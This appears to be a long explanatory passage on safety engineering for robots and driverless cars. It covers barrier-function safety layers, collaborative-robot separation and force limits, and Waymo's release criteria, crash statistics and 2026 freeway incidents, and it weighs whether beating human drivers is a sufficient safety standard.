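An abrupt switch to full braking can wear out motors and alarm passengers. A control barrier function lets engineers adjust the command gradually instead. They define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, then require

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. This lets the machine approach the boundary quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby. At each step the layer picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy asked for.

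Suppose the care-home robot's arm must stay at least half a metre from a resident. If d is the distance between them in metres, then h = d − 0.5. If the resident sits still and the arm approaches at speed v, h shrinks at rate v. With α set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.5.

At 1 metre the arm may approach at 0.5 m/s. The layer leaves a command of 0.4 m/s alone and cuts one of 0.8 to 0.5. If the resident leans forward at 0.3 m/s, the limit falls to 0.2. If she is still leaning forward at that speed when they are 0.7 metres apart, it becomes −0.1, and the arm has to back away. (This version assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A real one would also need the braking limit from the car example.)

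The Robotarium, a laboratory whose small wheeled robots outsiders can program over the internet, uses a safety layer based on barrier functions to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its staff do not need to verify the submitted code. A motion-capture system gives the layer the robots' positions. The guarantee such a layer provides depends on this information and on the model of how the machine moves. If the machine brakes more slowly than the model predicts, the guarantee no longer holds.

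### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks the policy's inputs. It measures how far each new image is from the training images, usually by comparing features that a network extracts from them, and triggers the fallback when the distance exceeds a threshold. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) discusses monitoring for a network that uses a camera to keep an uncrewed aircraft in the middle of a runway.

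Such a monitor could warn that the robot has entered a care home with patterned carpets unlike any in its recordings. But an unfamiliar image may be harmless, and a policy can also make a mistake with a familiar-looking one. At ten images a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 10,000 would interrupt the robot 3.6 times an hour. Raising the threshold for flagging an image reduces the interruptions but leaves more unfamiliar images unflagged. No threshold guarantees a safe outcome the way the braking formula does, so this monitor can supplement a physical limit but not replace it.

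### How far away the arm must stay

Robot safety engineers already have two well-developed limits for machines that work near people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out both. The first is speed and separation monitoring, which requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists the quantities that determine the minimum distance S:

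S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

The person approaches at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot moves at speed v_r until it starts braking, then covers its stopping distance B. The intrusion distance C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z is the error in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nobody measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

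The table applies this to the care-home robot. All the figures except the walking speed are invented. The arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, slowing at a constant rate.

| Part of the distance, in metres | Arm at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s | Arm at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.5 s | Arm at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches | 0.64 | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
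| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Intrusion and sensing error | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Minimum distance** | **1.09** | **2.13** | **0.69** |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the distance in every column. Each extra tenth of a second of perception time adds 26 centimetres at the higher arm speed.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation distance of only 0.236 metres for a modern industrial arm, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. That figure looks optimistic because it assumes that an arm moving at 5 m/s can stop in 0.1 seconds and within 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly from that speed in that time would travel 25 centimetres.

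Factories often simplify the rule by dividing the floor into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a robot that runs at full speed when people are in the green zone, slows when someone enters the yellow zone, and stops when someone enters the red zone. Engineers can also rearrange the formula to calculate the highest speed allowed at the current distance, as *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) does.

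### How hard it may touch

The separation rule would prevent the care-home robot from putting a cup in the resident's hand, because even at 0.1 m/s its arm would have to stop about 42 centimetres from her. For the last part of the handover, the robot needs the second limit, power and force limiting, which allows contact but restricts how hard it can press or strike.

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil from the blow, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps the body part, for example between its arm and a table. It sets force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds.

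Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the spring and μ the combined effective mass of the arm and the body part, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk).

Suppose the force limit for the chest is 200 newtons and its stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre. (These figures are invented.) An arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms striking a 40-kilogram torso gives μ = 1 / (1/5 + 1/40), or about 4.4 kilograms, and a speed limit of 0.6 m/s. Doubling the arm's moving mass lowers the speed limit to 0.45 m/s.

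A force of 200 newtons produces a pressure of 20 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres of padding, but 400 on a hard edge of half a square centimetre. Neither limit covers the temperature of the coffee, and an arm that touches a resident gently can still tip a hot cup into her lap.

### What ISO 10218 took over

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the texts:

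| Subject | Status in ISO 10218-2:2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculation of the separation distance | Binding annex |
| Force and pressure limits for 29 body regions | Same values, in an informative annex |
| Measuring forces and pressures on contact | Required by the main text, with the method in an informative annex |
| Contact with the face or head | Specific risk assessment required |
| Minimum reliability of certain safety functions | Binding annex |

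The contact limits are in an informative annex, which gives guidance but is not binding. Hartmann and colleagues still expect engineers to treat the limits as essential because the main text refers to them. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. This change is sensible because even a gentle arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

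The standard does not cover the care-home robot. Part 2 excludes medical and domestic settings, and Part 1 excludes healthcare robots and service robots that interact with the public. The robot's developers could use the formulas, but they would have to justify applying limits meant for factory workers to frail residents.

### The layer also has to find people

Auto GCAS has a terrain map and the Robotarium has motion capture, but a layer that enforces a separation distance in a care home has to detect people who walk, sit, lean and disappear behind furniture. Engineers often use another learned component to detect them. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a system that tracks points on a person's body, slows the robot when the person comes within 1.58 metres and stops it when the head comes within 0.85 metres. This restricts the robot less than a fixed zone does, but if an object hides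 part of the person, the system may misjudge where that part is.

If the layer relies on a learned detector, the developers have moved the verification problem from the policy to the detector. F3269 requires the input manager to check unassured data before the monitor uses them, but a consistency check cannot detect a resident whom every camera has missed.

Engineers can avoid some of this by giving the layer an easier task, such as detecting whether anything solid is within 1.09 metres instead of recognising a resident. A laser scanner can do this without machine learning, but the robot will also stop for chairs and curtains. A force limit is simpler still, because sensors in the joints can measure resistance whether or not a camera has detected anyone. Neither method works for a driverless car, because it cannot make contact safe at 30 mph, and if it braked hard for every plastic bag, the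 cars behind would run into it.

The layer and the policy may also fail on the same input. Suppose the robot's policy commands a dangerous movement once every ten hours, and the layer misses one such command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in 10,000 hours, which is the robot's allowance of 10⁻⁴ per hour. But a blanket over a resident's arm might make both the policy and the layer fail. If such shared failures mean the layer misses one in 20 of the policy's dangerous commands, a dangerous movement gets through every 200 hours, 50 times the allowance.

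The Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco had this weakness. After the collision, its software chose a fallback, pulling over, because of the same wrong estimate of where she was.

The usual reply is to give the layer sensors that work on different physical principles. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite experience from nuclear power, where operators could not make vital safety systems extremely reliable just by adding more of the same components. They also needed diversity, such as emergency diesel generators of different designs. A laser scanner and a camera are less likely to fail together than two cameras, but measuring how often both fail at once still takes a great deal of testing.

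### When protection gets in the way

A safety layer must also let the machine do its job, since a layer could prevent every collision by never letting the machine move. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should not intervene until 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

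Care-home staff could lose patience in the same way with a robot that keeps stopping in the corridor, and ask for a shorter separation distance. The formula allows a shorter distance only if the robot has faster sensing, better brakes or a slower arm. If the developers shorten the distance without one of these changes, the layer no longer guarantees what it did.

### When stopping is dangerous

The design depends on having a safe fallback. This is easy for most factory robots, because an arm that stops usually stays where it is. The care-home robot can stop too, but braking at the rate given in the table would tilt the surface of the coffee by about 19 degrees, enough to spill an open cup that is nearly full.

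A driverless car that can no longer continue must reach a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin stress that this is only the least risky state available and may still be unacceptable. On a motorway, the best place to stop is usually the hard shoulder, and stopping in a live lane is usually unsafe. A remote operator could try to move a damaged car from the lane to the shoulder, but the connection might drop halfway or the car might swerve into faster traffic, so sometimes both staying and moving are unacceptable.

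They suggest restricting the ODD so that a car drives only where such a manoeuvre can end acceptably. This applies F3269's coverage rule to roads. The restriction could exclude a tunnel with no shoulder, even if the car drives through it well.

Another reply is to let the car keep driving in a degraded mode. A car that has lost one of its sensors might continue slowly to the next exit instead of stopping at once. This is often safer, but the fallback now has to steer, follow a lane and avoid other vehicles with less information than before. As it takes on more of the driving, it becomes less like the simple, verifiable function that the argument for a separate safety layer depends on.

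A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle in a clear area, which is safe only while it has fuel or charge. A humanoid robot that cuts the power to its legs falls over, possibly onto the person it has just detected. Its fallback has to keep it balanced, perhaps while it kneels or sits down, which requires working motors, sensors and power when any of these may be faulty.

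### When the movement is safe but the action is wrong

Suppose the care-home robot gives ordinary coffee to a resident who can swallow only thickened drinks. She may choke even though the arm stays within its limits on speed, separation and force. Engineers could add a rule about that drink, but they would have to foresee the danger, and they would need to do the same for many other household tasks.

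Checks on language have the opposite gap. *From bits to atoms* points out that screening an instruction for harmful wording does not verify that the resulting action respects physical limits, and recommends checking both. That would catch more mistakes, but a checker that could detect the wrong drink would have to identify the resident, have a record of her diet and determine what is in the cup. It would probably be another learned system, about as hard to verify as the policy.

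### Where the argument works

A safety layer works well when engineers can state the danger as a limit on something they can measure directly, and when the machine can reach a safe state from everywhere it operates. A virtual fence for a drone over empty land, a cap on a robot arm's force, and a laser scanner that stops a factory robot when someone comes close all meet both conditions. For these uses, engineers can rely on the layer for most of the safety argument about the harm it addresses. They can rely on it much less for a car in city traffic or a robot that chooses what to give people.

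Hobbs and colleagues do not offer runtime assurance as a substitute for confidence in the main controller. They also advise against using it where a simple controller would be enough, because the layer adds cost and more parts that can fail.

Even an imperfect safety layer can make testing manageable. Without one, the care-home robot's developers would need 30,000 hours without a dangerous movement to show with 95% confidence that it stays within its allowance. With a layer that misses one dangerous command in 1,000, the policy may issue such a command once every ten hours, and 30 hours without one would show with the same confidence that it meets this limit. The developers could test the layer separately by staging 3,000 dangerous commands and checking that it stops them all. The shorter test is sufficient only if the staged commands resemble the policy's actual mistakes, and a retrained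 policy may make different ones.

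## How has a driverless-car developer decided that its system is ready?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reviews each new version of its driving system against twelve criteria. Its managers then decide whether to release the version, where, and for how many miles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, presents this method as a way to put AUR into practice. The method covers harm from malfunctions, functional insufficiencies, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, so it combines the scope of ISO 26262 with that of ISO 21448.

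The review is a prediction based on simulation, test tracks and earlier driving. Waymo has since published a crash record that supports much of the prediction for city streets. Its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways, and California barred them from freeways in November 2026.

### Three layers and twelve criteria

Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. The architectural layer is the vehicle, with its sensors and computers. The behavioural layer is how the car drives. The operational layer is the service around it, including passengers, remote assistance, roadside help and maintenance.

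A single crash can involve more than one layer. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, mentions a lawsuit by a badly hurt cyclist. The cyclist says that a Waymo car pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger opened a door into her path, although the car had a system meant to prevent this. Her account would involve both driving behaviour, which includes choosing where to stop, and the operation of the service, which includes getting passengers out safely.

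Criteria 1 to 3 in the table detect weaknesses in the design, 4 to 9 detect poor driving, and 10 to 12 detect problems that appear during testing or service.

| | Criterion | What it detects | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System safety | Causes of harm that still need a safety measure | All |
| 2 | Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Architectural |
| 3 | Verification and validation | Requirements that the system has not met | All |
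| 4 | Collision avoidance testing | Failure to avoid conflicts that other road users start | Behavioural |
| 5 | Predicted collision risk | A crash rate that compares badly with human drivers' | Behavioural |
| 6 | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Behavioural |
| 7 | Rules of the road | Breaches of traffic law | Behavioural |
| 8 | Vulnerable road users | Poor driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
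| 9 | High severity | Poor driving in situations that could badly injure someone | Behavioural |
| 10 | Conservative severity estimates | Bugs that could do serious harm in the worst plausible case | Architectural, behavioural |
| 11 | Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour | All |
| 12 | Field safety | New problems in cars already in service | All |

Some of these criteria measure whether the company has finished a piece of work. Under risk management, for example, any individual risk that stays above "very low" after the engineers have dealt with it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. Reviewers check how many are open and how many are late.

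### Four of the criteria in detail

To assess predicted collision risk, analysts estimate how many crashes per million miles the new version would have at each level of severity, and compare this with an adjusted rate for human drivers. They count real collisions and near misses from testing and past service, and add simulated ones. For instance, if a test driver braked just before a crash, analysts can simulate what the car would have done without the driver.

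Reviewers also check whether the new version is worse than the old one. In an invented example, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles on the same streets, the old version had 0.6, and the new one is predicted to have 0.8. The new version's predicted rate is far below the human rate, but the reviewers would still want to know what caused the increase. If the whole increase came from turns across the path of cyclists, the average would hide a serious fault.

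The high-severity criterion deals with crashes too rare to affect that average. Analysts list the foreseeable situations with a high potential for injury, check how well their tests cover the list, and assess how the car performs in each type of conflict. They also track how often they discover new situations, because frequent discoveries mean that many are still missing from the list. This reasoning resembles the rule of Turing and Good. Within each group, analysts prioritize the more frequent situations, which is efficient but leaves some of the risk from heavy-tailed hazards.

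A car could do well on both of these criteria by stopping whenever it was unsure. The impeded-progress criterion guards against this by setting target rates for improper stops, slow driving and strandings, in which someone has to retrieve the car. Analysts look separately at stops near high-speed routes, at delays to other traffic and at how much these events add to the predicted crash rate. The size of the fleet also affects the targets, because hundreds of cars stranded by the same power cut could block ambulances across a city.

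The field safety criterion applies after release. A team monitors the fleet for risks that nobody has identified or accepted, and can suspend all or part of the service. Unlike the other criteria, this one doesn't depend on a correct prediction, but it works only if the team notices a problem early and judges correctly when it is over.

### Why Waymo does not add up the risks

Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can currently combine risks from such different sources into one fully quantitative total. The criteria's results have no common unit. They include crashes per million miles, pass rates for groups of scenarios, counts of overdue issues and written judgements about driving near pedestrians. The results also overlap, because the review of vulnerable road users draws on events from all the other criteria. A simple sum could therefore count a near miss with a cyclist two or three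 times.

This description of the difficulty is fair, since Salem and colleagues could total the risks in their Risk Management Core example only by assuming some of the figures. The drawback of Waymo's approach is that outsiders cannot check the conclusion. They could dispute an estimated total, but a "qualitative aggregation" by a committee depends on its members' judgement.

Three tiers of people make that judgement:

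1. Each method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes targets, applies the method to the new version and reports the results.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders from different parts of the company reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets and decides on the release.

The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation. This matters because a team that has spent months on a release will be tempted to argue that a missed target was too strict. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a version that misses a target does not automatically fail the review. But a single event can block a release or restrict cars already on the road, and Favarò and colleagues report that both have happened.

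### Limiting how far a new version drives

The board can also approve a version with restrictions. It can leave a condition such as dense fog out of the ODD, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. For example, it might allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain because the car's performance may be less certain there, even if the rain in both cities is within the permitted range.

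Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best estimate for a new version is 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles, but the evidence does not rule out 0.2. If the higher figure is true, a fleet that drives 50 million miles will have ten such crashes on average. Capping the fleet at 2 million miles lowers that average to 0.4.

A cap on the number of cars limits the total harm from a mistaken prediction, but it does not make any single mile safer. A pedestrian who meets one of the first hundred cars faces the same risk from it as if there were ten thousand. The cap can therefore support a claim that society would accept the total harm, but not a claim that the risk to her is reasonable.

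A small rollout is also a weak test for rare harm. Even at the higher rate, the fleet has about a two-in-three chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious-injury crash, so the monitoring team has to watch for warning signs that occur more often than such crashes, such as near misses and unexpected manoeuvres.

### Limits of the published method

The twelve criteria have no numerical thresholds. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measurements can represent residual risk. Until they agree, two companies could both say they had applied the same criteria even if one required half the injury rate of human drivers and the other only required matching it.

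Favarò and colleagues also say that the criteria are not sufficient to establish AUR. A company needs sound engineering before the review and the people and tools to carry it out, and the paper covers neither. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, calls the method a "proven model" but acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness. "Proven" is too strong for a method whose pass marks are secret, although Waymo has disclosed more about its decisions than regulators require.

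### The safety case and its indicators

Waymo decides whether to release a version through a process it calls its safety framework, and it argues separately, in a safety case, that this process is sound. Each criterion forms a branch of the safety case. For the predicted collision risk criterion, for example, Waymo has to argue that a crash rate is a reasonable thing to measure and that its simulations can predict one.

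A separate team of safety specialists writes the safety case, so that the people who run a method do not also vouch for it. The owners of the methods check that the team has described their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but because all of these people work for Waymo, it offers less protection against an assumption that everyone in the company shares.

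UL 4600 addresses this weakness with safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has evidence that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a developer that claims its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes could count how often they enter one per million freeway miles and set a threshold of one. Three entries in a million miles would then oblige the developer to re-examine the claim, whatever the crash rate.

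Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its own safety case. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle is proficient, meaning that it drives safely when everything is working.
- It is fail-safe, so it stays acceptably safe when something breaks.
- The company is continuously improving and resolves safety problems as it finds them.
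- The vehicle is resilient to foreseeable misuse and to events that nobody can avoid.
- The company is trustworthy.

Aurora starts from the ways harm could arise, while Waymo starts from its methods for detecting it. Aurora's structure makes it easier to see whether a whole category of harm is missing. Its first two claims roughly match the division between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and its last makes the company's own conduct part of the argument. Waymo's structure shows more clearly what the staff do before a release. Neither company has published the thresholds an outsider would need to judge whether its claims are true.

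The difference will matter more as Aurora's fleet grows. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Aurora plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030.

### The crash record on city streets

Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes with those of human drivers and publish the results online. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

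| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human crash rate, cars driving the same distance would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes, while Waymo's were in about 180. In the serious category, Waymo's cars were in three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

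Waymo's crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and include crashes that were another driver's fault. The human figures come from police records in the same counties. Analysts give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They count vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing a single company's cars with the rate per 200 miles would make them look twice as dangerous as they are.

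The researchers also adjust the human injury rate upward, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison needs no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction does not explain the result.

The reduction depends heavily on the local human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, whereas the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. It also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

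An outside study reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people normally report to the police.

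According to the abstract of the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, researchers working on the second figure read the account of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This is partly subjective, but it avoids comparing a scraped undercarriage with a collision serious enough for a police report. The results behind the 68% figure varied widely between cities, from a 76% reduction in Phoenix to a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

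*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder, so some of the difference may come from where the cars drove. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

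Crash counts are easy to misread without mileage. Land Line reports that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November, which mainly reflects how many of these vehicles Waymo runs. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

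Both studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. They do not settle whether beating human drivers is the right test, and Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The comparison combines data from many software versions, so it cannot show that any particular release was ready. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It also leaves out freeways, where they have driven relatively few miles.

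### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to Baron, a Waymo engineering director said at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can be different there. Freeway construction zones were therefore a known hazard, and ISO 21448 would place them in area 2 if the car handled them dangerously.

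The table lists the events of 2026. Those up to June come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA. Later events come from press accounts of Waymo's November filings, including Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

| Date | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
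| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
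| 9 November | Three entered a construction area marked with cones | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a construction zone on a freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

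Through its field safety process, Waymo noticed the problem quickly but misjudged when it was over. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents the day after five cars had entered construction zones, and it restricted freeway driving without waiting for a crash. The company allowed freeway driving again after its first response in April and after the June recall, and both times cars later drove into closed lanes. It narrowed the permitted conditions on 6 November, but more cars drove into closed lanes three days later.

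Waymo said that in the spring incidents its software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. This helps to explain why the fault was hard to fix. A car that stops on a freeway for a misplaced cone can also cause a crash, so making it more cautious about cones may make it more likely to stop in fast traffic. Waymo's criteria cover both dangers but include no published rule for trading one against the other.

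Waymo stresses that the incidents in October and November involved no collisions or injuries, but this is weak reassurance. Even if the eleven incidents had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision in almost one such incident in four. They were not independent, because several cars entered the same closures.

The DMV based its decision on a single dangerous behaviour that had recurred after Waymo said it had fixed it. The crash statistics cover other roads and average over all of a fleet's driving, so the decision does not contradict them. Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs both kinds of evidence. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will consider lifting the bar once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and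 emergency vehicles.

### Other recalls

Waymo's handling of school buses raised the same doubt about whether a fix had worked. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars could stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went out. It had already updated the software. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

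In other cases Waymo restricted where its cars could drive while it worked on a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The first incident, on 20 April, involved an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

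On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes and, as an interim remedy, kept them off freeways. Such a restriction is the most dependable remedy available because it works even if the engineers have misunderstood the fault.

Waymo filed a second recall that day, after a crash on 8 May. A car had correctly stopped at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it recognised hand signals.

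## Is it enough to be safer than a human driver?

California barred Waymo from its freeways even though the company reported no injuries in the closed lanes and its cars hurt far fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. Positive risk balance requires only that the cars do less harm overall than human drivers, so a regulator applying it would have had less reason to act.

### The case for counting lives

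The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, made the criterion prominent. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission found that automated driving is an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers. This goes further than permitting such cars, because it implies that keeping them off the road is wrong.

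At the current American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering 100 billion miles a year would cause 1,100 deaths. Cars with a death rate one fifth lower would cause 880. If regulators delayed these cars for three years so that engineers could improve them further, 660 more people would die. Positive risk balance gives these deaths the same weight as deaths caused by driverless cars. Public opinion tends to give them too little weight, because nobody can tell who would have been saved, whereas a person killed by a driverless car becomes widely known.

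The argument depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Showing that their death rate is one fifth lower takes about 11 billion miles of driving, so before release the figure of 660 lives is a forecast.

Koopman and Widen observe that people in the industry often presume that positive risk balance ensures AUR. But a system can have either one without the other. A car might be safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that kills ten people a year and would cost a few dollars to fix. Few people would call that risk reasonable. Conversely, a village might accept a driverless shuttle that is slightly more dangerous than the bus it replaces if the bus company can no longer find drivers.

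European Union law nearly merges the two ideas. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. A vehicle that is only as safe as a manually driven one therefore passes, whereas positive risk balance requires it to be safer. A footnote suggests an overall criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate.

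### Which human driver?

"Safer than a human" means little until somebody says which human. Suppose that drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones cover 10% of all miles and have 22 injury crashes per million miles, and that everyone else has 2. The average is

0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.

Suppose also that drivers who keep to the speed limit and leave generous gaps have 1.5. The table compares a driverless car that has 2.5 injury crashes per million miles with each group. (All these figures are invented.)

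| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | The driverless car's rate is |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4.0 | 38% lower |
| Sober and attentive driver | 2.0 | 25% higher |
| Competent and careful driver | 1.5 | 67% higher |

The average is the right benchmark for predicting total harm if the car replaces a typical mix of drivers. If its passengers are mostly people leaving bars, it prevents far more crashes than you would predict from the average. But a sober, attentive person is in more danger riding in this car than driving.

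The comparison also depends on which vehicle the human drives. Op den Camp and de Gelder define positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. Crash statistics include old cars without automatic emergency braking, so a new driverless car can look safer than human drivers partly because the car is newer.

Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is much safer than driving, so robotaxis that attract its passengers could increase deaths. Suppose that driving carries 10 units of risk per mile, a robotaxi 8 and a bus 1. If 30% of the robotaxi's passengers would otherwise have taken the bus and the rest would have driven, their average risk per mile rises from 7.3 to 8, even though the robotaxi is 20% safer than a human driver.

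Besides average crash rates, Waymo uses a second benchmark for collision avoidance testing. Favarò and colleagues give the example of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Analysts put the car and such a model through the same conflicts, each started by another road user. They score whether the car did better, worse or equally well at avoiding a collision or limiting injury, and each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score.

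This benchmark is more demanding than the average driver, but it covers only how the car responds to other people's mistakes. A car could meet it and still cause conflicts itself, so other criteria are needed to detect those. On city streets, the choice of benchmark probably does not change the conclusion about Waymo. Even if sober, attentive drivers had half the average injury crash rate, as in the invented example, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

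### The competent and careful driver

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a good driver over an average one as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent human drivers". The EU regulation tells manufacturers setting acceptance criteria to consider, where available, accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. But its definition of unreasonable risk uses a second human benchmark, a "manually driven" vehicle. If that means a vehicle driven by an average person, the risk from the car in the table would not count as unreasonable, even though the car would do much worse than a competent and careful driver.

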